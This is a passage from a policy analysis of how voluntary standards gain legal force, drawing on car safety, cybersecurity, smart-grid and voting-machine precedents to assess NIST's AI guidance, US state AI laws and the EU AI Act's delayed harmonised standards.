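Carmakers in the United States made a more successful promise. In March 2016, 20 companies that together sold more than 99% of the country's new cars promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022. The system uses sensors to detect an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not. The carmakers made the promise to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers.

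The institute expected the pledge to get the brakes into new vehicles about three years sooner than a regulation would. Every year the two organisations published the share of each carmaker's new vehicles that had the brakes. In December 2023 the institute announced that all 20 carmakers had kept the pledge.

This pledge was easier to keep and to check than most AI safety promises. It was easy to tell whether a car had the brakes, and the institute could test them on a track. Sensors were becoming cheap, and the institute's safety ratings already helped carmakers that installed the brakes sell more cars. Some carmakers would surely have fitted the brakes without any pledge, so the pledge did not cause all of the increase.

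The pledge was also easy to meet. A car could qualify by cutting 10 miles per hour off its speed in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour. In 2021 Congress ordered the regulator to write a binding rule, and the rule it issued in 2024 was far stricter. From 2029, cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' trade association challenged this rule in court in January 2025. As the inequality would suggest, the industry resisted the costly rule after keeping the cheap pledge.

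### Cybersecurity

The closest precedent for NIST's work on AI is its Cybersecurity Framework. NIST published it in 2014, after an executive order called for voluntary guidance to protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure from hackers. Companies helped develop it, and many organisations in the United States and abroad say they use it.

Nobody knows how many do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined the question several times. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), it reported on the use of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which was then eight years old. The responsible agencies had determined the extent of its use in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. They had taken first steps in four others and had not begun in the remaining nine.

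The main difficulty was that private companies did not have to tell the agencies whether they used the framework. Its flexibility added to the problem, because each organisation can pick the parts that suit it. A company that rebuilt its defences around the framework and one that consulted it once and changed nothing can both say that they use it.

Surveys give only limited evidence of how many companies follow voluntary standards. If an agency asks 1,000 water companies whether they use a voluntary security framework, and 100 reply, of which 80 use it, the true rate of use could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Companies that ignore the framework are also probably less likely to reply. Even a precise figure would not show whether the framework prevented any attacks.

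The framework may still have succeeded, but after eight years the government could not show that it had. NIST's AI guidance has the same weakness because companies do not have to report whether they follow it.

### What successful promises have in common

The emergency braking pledge had five advantages: a requirement that outsiders could check, few companies, a low cost, public reporting on each company, and a credible threat of regulation. Each of the other schemes lacked at least one.

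| Scheme | Checkable requirement | Companies | Cost of complying | Public reporting by company | Threat of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Yes | 20 | Low | Every year | Strong | All 20 complied |
| Responsible Care, before certification | Partly | More than 100 | High for pollution | Little on the codes | Moderate | Fewer accidents but no cut in pollution |
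| Cybersecurity Framework | No | Thousands | Varies | None required | Varies by sector | Mostly unknown |
| 2023 AI commitments | Partly | 16 | Varies | Required for one of eight | Moderate | Average score of 53% |
| June 2026 access scheme | Only by insiders | A handful | Moderate | None | Strong | Wide agreement; submissions unknown |
| September 2026 accord | Partly | 6 | Low so far | None announced | Uncertain | First deadline on 31 December |

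Six cases are too few to show how much each advantage matters, especially since the one clear success had all five. Some of the entries are also matters of judgement, such as how seriously companies took the threat of regulation in 2023. But a checkable requirement probably comes first, because public reporting needs something definite to report, and a government that threatens to regulate an industry for failing to meet a standard has to be able to tell whether it has failed.

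Companies have less incentive to free ride when there are few of them. In the example of the ten developers, each company's safeguards cost it $20 million and brought the industry $50 million, of which the company itself received only $5 million. If only two companies shared the $50 million, each would receive $25 million from its own safeguards and would pay for them whatever the other did. Frontier AI has few enough leading developers for this to matter, although the pause pledges show that even a few companies in fierce competition can break an expensive promise.

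The threat of regulation can give companies a reason to follow a standard that otherwise benefits them little, but only while they believe the threat and think that complying makes strict rules less likely. If they expect strict rules or no rules regardless of what they do, the threat gives them no reason to comply.

NIST's documentation draft meets these criteria fairly well. Filling in a template takes little effort, and outsiders can check the completed document. The draft leaves test results optional, but NIST or a group of customers could publish a yearly list of the developers that meet a stricter profile. This would need no new legal powers, and the carmakers' pledge worked in much the same way.

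A standard that delayed the release of a dangerous model would be a far harder test of voluntary compliance. Following it would cost a developer much more than using a template, and most of the benefit would go to other people. None of the voluntary schemes above has shown that companies will keep such a promise when it becomes expensive.

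## What happens when laws rely on voluntary standards

A government that doubts companies will keep an expensive promise can attach legal consequences to a standard someone else wrote. The drafters may still call the standard voluntary, but a company that ignores it could lose a lawsuit, a contract or the right to sell its product. The government also takes a risk, because its law cannot fully work until the standard is ready, and it has little control over the drafters.

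### Routes to legal force

#### A rule that cites the standard

The most direct way for a regulator to make a voluntary standard binding is to name it in a rule. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and US federal agencies have done it with thousands of private standards. An agency must name a particular edition, and later editions have no legal force until it amends the rule. A private committee therefore cannot change the law on its own, but the law can fall years behind the committee's latest edition.

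Turning voluntary standards into law went badly for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. In 1971 the new agency used a temporary power to adopt existing consensus standards in bulk, without the usual public procedure. Many dealt with trivia such as the shape of toilet seats, and OSHA revoked about 900 provisions in 1978. In 1984 it dropped another group because they used the word "should" and so were only advice, which it could not enforce.

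NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is mostly advice, so legislators who made it compulsory would run into the same difficulty. So far they have usually required less. A 2025 Montana law, for example, requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that "considers" NIST's framework or a similar one.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies the same idea to frontier AI. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

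If the NIST consortium helped produce a respected test for dangerous abilities, these developers would have to explain publicly how they dealt with such standards, but they could still decline to use the test. California's emergency services office may also let developers report serious incidents under an equivalent federal scheme instead of the state's, even if that scheme is only a guidance document.

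Like California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that how California carries out SB 53 will matter well beyond the state.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The regulator would need test methods, and NIST, which is in the same department, would be an obvious source.

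#### Presumption of conformity

In many EU product laws, legislators set the goals and a harmonised standard describes one way to meet them. Once the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the corresponding part of the law, unless somebody shows otherwise. A company can use another method, but must then show that it is good enough. The first AI standard to gain this status was EN 18286, on quality management, in October 2026.

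Standards that carry this much weight are hard to treat as private documents. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the Commission should have given two non-profits free access to several of them, mostly on toy safety. The ruling helps people who want to read the law without paying for it, but standards bodies earn much of their income from selling their texts. If governments want free standards, they may have to pay more towards writing them.

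#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that follows a named standard or framework but does not punish one that ignores it. Ohio passed an early version for cybersecurity in 2018, which gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Texas has applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids, among other things, developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

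Texas gives companies a legal defence if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's profile, but NIST did not write the profile for this purpose. Its 200 or so suggestions are optional, so nobody knows how many a company must follow to qualify. Federal officials could also change the defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature. Companies that dislike the result could switch to another recognised framework.

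Colorado's AI act of 2024 gave NIST's framework a larger role. As passed, it required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme, and it named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for that programme. It also gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with one of the two. But legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its content, so the defence may not survive in its 2024 form.

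A safe harbour is worth no more to a company than the liability it removes. The maximum penalty in Texas for a single violation is $200,000. A company that thinks it has a 5% chance of paying that once would spend at most $10,000 on protection, which would hardly cover the cost of reading 200 suggestions and deciding what to do about them. The defence is more attractive to a company that could face hundreds of violations at once.

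#### Purchasing conditions

Governments can require their suppliers to follow a standard without regulating anyone else. In December 2025, OMB told federal agencies that buy large language models to ask for documents such as model cards, which many developers had been publishing voluntarily. If NIST's documentation template becomes a standard, an agency could ask for that format by adding a sentence to a contract.

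The Defense Department's experience suggests that requiring companies to follow a standard will not be enough without checks. Since the end of 2017, its contractors have had to follow NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information, but for years the department mostly relied on their own claims of compliance. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that the contractors it checked had not consistently followed the guidance. In November 2025 the department began writing assessment requirements into new contracts, and it is phasing in outside checks for many suppliers.

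Purchasing conditions also give the government the least power over companies that depend little on its money. A developer with billions of dollars in private sales can give up a government contract, while a small defence supplier usually cannot.

#### Stock-exchange listing rules

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that want long-term investors, has proposed conditions on AI for the companies whose shares it lists. The conditions would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to a press release of 1 December in Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

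The proposal has no force until the SEC approves it. The SEC can take up to 240 days from the date it publishes a proposal, so a decision on the AI rules might not come until the second half of 2027. The SEC's *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* (2026) extended the deadline for a decision on an unrelated rule eight weeks after the exchange filed it on 2 June 2026.

Much would depend on the standard the examiner used. Companies already listed on the Long-Term Stock Exchange write their own long-term policies, based on five principles in the exchange's rules, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the AI rules worked the same way, an examiner would check whether a company had kept its own promises, however modest. A common standard would let investors compare companies.

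Developers could also avoid the rules by listing only on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. A federal appeals court might also reject the rules. In December 2024, one struck down a Nasdaq rule on disclosing board diversity because it had too little to do with the purposes of securities law. An exchange defending AI safety rules would have a better argument, since a serious accident could wipe out much of a developer's value, but the court's decision makes the outcome uncertain.

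#### Evidence of reasonable care

A standard can matter in court even if no legislator or regulator has mentioned it. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side can point to a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Following an industry standard is not decisive evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court heard a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings, but few tug owners at the time supplied one. The court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI developer that followed a weak standard written by its own industry could be held liable for the same reason.

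AI has no ruling of similar standing yet, but the possibility of one may already influence how companies behave on standards committees. Suppose a developer helps write a guideline recommending a $50,000 test, skips the test and then releases a model with the fault it would have found. The developer's lawyers could hardly argue that nobody knew about the precaution. Companies that foresee this have a reason to oppose demanding recommendations in a guideline, even if no law requires them to follow it.

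### The smart grid

In 2007, Congress tried an arrangement for the electricity network much like the NIST consortium. The Energy Independence and Security Act, signed that December, gave NIST the job of coordinating standards for a "smart grid", in which meters, substations and control centres made by different companies could exchange data. Once NIST's work had led to "sufficient consensus", the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) was to begin adopting the standards in a formal rule. Congress left FERC to judge whether there was enough consensus and set no deadline.

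NIST set up the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel in November 2009. More than 600 organisations joined, in 22 categories that included utilities, equipment makers, state regulators and consumer groups. In October 2010 NIST told FERC that five families of international standards were ready for it to consider. The standards covered the data that control centres use, communication within substations and between control centres, and the security of those communications.

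Many of the experts who spoke to FERC at a conference in January 2011 wanted it to wait. They worried about gaps in cybersecurity and about the side effects of fixing individual standards too early. Another objection was that NIST had chosen the five families before the panel had a full process for reviewing them. Even NIST advised FERC that it could encourage the use of the whole framework without adopting particular standards. On 19 July 2011, three years and seven months after the act, FERC found too little consensus and closed the case.

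This had little effect on the utilities. No legal duty depended on the standards, and the government had awarded about $3.4 billion in smart-grid grants in October 2009, before NIST published the first version of its framework. Utilities kept buying equipment and using the standards they found helpful, including some of the five families. In 2014 FERC listed several smart-grid standards from another private body, but only as guidance.

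FERC's decision was defensible, since imposing standards whose security worried the experts would have been unwise, and refusing left the panel free to improve them. But under the act, FERC could only adopt the standards or keep waiting. It could not commission a replacement or adopt a temporary rule, so the power to reject a poor standard did not help the government get a better one.

A regulator making the same judgement about AI would have even less evidence. The smart-grid panel had defined categories of members and a voting procedure. The NIST consortium does not vote on standards, and its members may not speak freely about its work, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether members agreed or had just stayed silent. A regulator would probably have to wait until a private standards body had voted on the text.

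### Voting machines

States run American elections and decide which voting machines to buy. The Federal Election Commission published the first national standards for the machines in January 1990 and revised them in 2002, but both versions were voluntary.

After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in October 2002. The act created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which adopts voluntary guidelines for voting machines and certifies those that meet them. A committee chaired by NIST's director drafts the guidelines, and at least three of the EAC's four commissioners must approve them.

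States then turned the voluntary guidelines into law. About a dozen require full federal certification before a county can use a machine. Many others require testing against the federal guidelines or in a federally accredited laboratory. A manufacturer that wants to sell nationwide therefore has little choice but to comply.

The guidelines were late. The first commissioners took office more than nine months after the date set in the act. The EAC adopted its first guidelines on 13 December 2005, 19 days before separate, compulsory requirements on matters such as access for disabled voters took effect, and gave manufacturers two years before the guidelines applied. States had federal money to spend and a deadline to meet, so they mostly bought machines built to the 2002 standards. The EAC did not certify its first machine until February 2009.

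Replacing the 2005 guidelines took even longer. NIST's committee delivered a thorough rewrite in 2007, but the EAC never adopted it. From December 2010 to the end of 2014, the EAC had too few commissioners to adopt anything because the Senate had not confirmed new ones. The EAC approved a modest update in March 2015 and a new version, known as VVSG 2.0, in February 2021. Laboratories then needed accreditation to test machines against VVSG 2.0, which took until late 2022. The first machine was certified to it in the summer of 2025.

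Manufacturers kept certifying new machines against the older guidelines, which dated from 2005, and the EAC stopped accepting new applications under them only in November 2023. Keeping the old standard in force allowed elections to go ahead without interruption. But voters in states that required federal certification had to rely on security rules that many experts considered outdated, and a manufacturer with a better design had no newer standard to certify it against.

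States could also reject voting machines that had passed national testing. In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, hired university researchers to attack the systems then in use. They found serious weaknesses in every system they examined. Bowen withdrew the state's approval, then restored it for most of the machines under strict conditions. State law gave her this power, and few other states had the money or expertise to do the same.

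Part of the delay was political, because the Election Assistance Commission had empty seats that the standard's drafters had no power to fill. But a finished standard can also take a long time to affect products, because laboratories have to learn the tests and manufacturers have to redesign their machines. If certifying AI models took as long as certifying voting machines, the standard would describe models that were no longer in use.

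### The EU AI Act

The EU has given AI standards a far larger legal role than the United States has. The EU's AI Act requires, in general terms, that "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. Harmonised standards are supposed to explain what these requirements mean in practice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects |
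| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss a second deadline, set in June |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to speed up drafting |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The EU adopts the postponement, and CEN and CENELEC announce the publication of EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
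| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Some of the delay was predictable. The Commission made its request more than a year before the EU published the final act, so JTC 21 began writing details for a law whose text was still changing. Its members also had to agree on fundamental rights, a subject product standards rarely cover.

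#### One standard out of many

EN 18286 sets requirements for how a provider of AI systems manages quality, from defining its procedures to keeping them up to date. It is the first standard written to support the act and applies to every sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the act. EN 18286, the replacement, took another two years.

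The standard became legally useful only when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), about three years and five months after the original request. The other standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

The presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and follows EN 18286. Authorities must presume that it meets the act's article on quality management, but not that its training data are suitable or its rankings accurate, because those are separate duties with separate standards. Until those standards are available, the company has to decide what counts as accurate enough and be ready to defend its answer.

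#### Moving the deadline

The EU responded to the missing standards mainly by giving companies more time. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected because of late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and systems for checking products, so JTC 21 was not the only cause.

The EU published the law postponing the high-risk duties on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for uses such as hiring were due to begin. It delayed the duties for those uses by 16 months and the duties for AI built into regulated products by 12. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law uses fixed dates, so companies can plan and a slow standards committee can't automatically delay the duties.

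Companies had a fair complaint, because a small firm asked to prove that its product is robust, without any agreed measure of robustness, might spend a great deal on lawyers and still get it wrong. But the delay also postpones protections for other people. If employers use a tool to screen 10,000 applicants a month, they will screen 160,000 people over 16 months before the act's high-risk protections apply. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still cover those applicants, but they may struggle to prove a violation without the records that the act would require.

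The postponement also rewards slow work on the standards, whether or not anyone intended it. If compliance would cost a company €100,000 a month, a 16-month delay saves it €1.6 million. No evidence shows that companies on JTC 21 stalled for this reason, and many wanted the standards early so they could prepare. But committee members who oppose the duties now know that missing deadlines can delay those duties.

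#### Who can reject a European standard

National standards bodies vote on the text, and the Commission then decides whether to cite it. The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions or withdraw the citation later. National governments and the European Parliament can object formally, but the Commission decides.

This gives the EU a real check on quality, and the Commission's view of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it is prepared to use that check. The EU has much less power over timing. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the Commission cannot fine them for missing a deadline or order their volunteers to attend more meetings. If it rejected a bad draft just before the duties began, companies would have no standard to follow, so a late draft puts pressure on the Commission to accept it.

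#### Common specifications

As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the Commission write "common specifications", technical rules that give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission can do this if the standards bodies decline its request, miss the deadline, ignore the terms of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights.

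Before using this power, the Commission must also find that no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. JTC 21 can weaken the case for that finding by showing that its drafts are nearly complete, even after missing several deadlines. The Commission must also consult outside experts and win the support of a committee of national governments. When it later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the matching parts of the specification.

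Common specifications are also harder to ignore than harmonised standards, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. This would give officials considerable influence over how companies build their products, which is partly why industry groups want the Commission to adopt them only as a last resort.

The Commission has written such rules for other products. In 2022 it adopted common specifications for some of the highest-risk medical tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis C. These give figures for how reliably a test must detect an infection, and laboratories can check whether a test meets them by using samples whose infection status they know. A specification for fairness in hiring software would be much harder to write, because officials would face the same disagreements about measurement and values that slowed JTC 21, probably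 with fewer technical experts to help.

The Commission had apparently adopted no common specifications under the AI Act by October 2026, preferring to wait for JTC 21. Waiting may be sensible where the committee is nearly finished. On other subjects, the Commission could prepare a specification in parallel and announce a date for adopting it. Companies that wanted to shape the rules would then have to agree on a standard before that date instead of stalling. FERC never had such leverage over the smart-grid panel, and the old voting-machine guidelines put no pressure on anyone to finish the new ones.

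No harmonised standards are on the way for general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, and it refers developers to the Code of Practice instead. Following the Code can help a developer show that it complies, but does not create a presumption of conformity. The EU therefore still relies on a voluntary document for the most capable models, though one backed by a binding law.

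In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standard-setting since 2012, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The aim is to write standards faster and give smaller companies more of a voice, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

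These aims can conflict, since a committee with more people usually has more objections to settle. Publishing drafts and minutes would take some staff time, but it would let the Commission and the public see a dispute months before it caused a missed deadline. It would also fit the European Ombudsman's call for transparency. The Parliament and national governments must still approve the proposed regulation, so it will probably come too late to help JTC 21 before December 2027.
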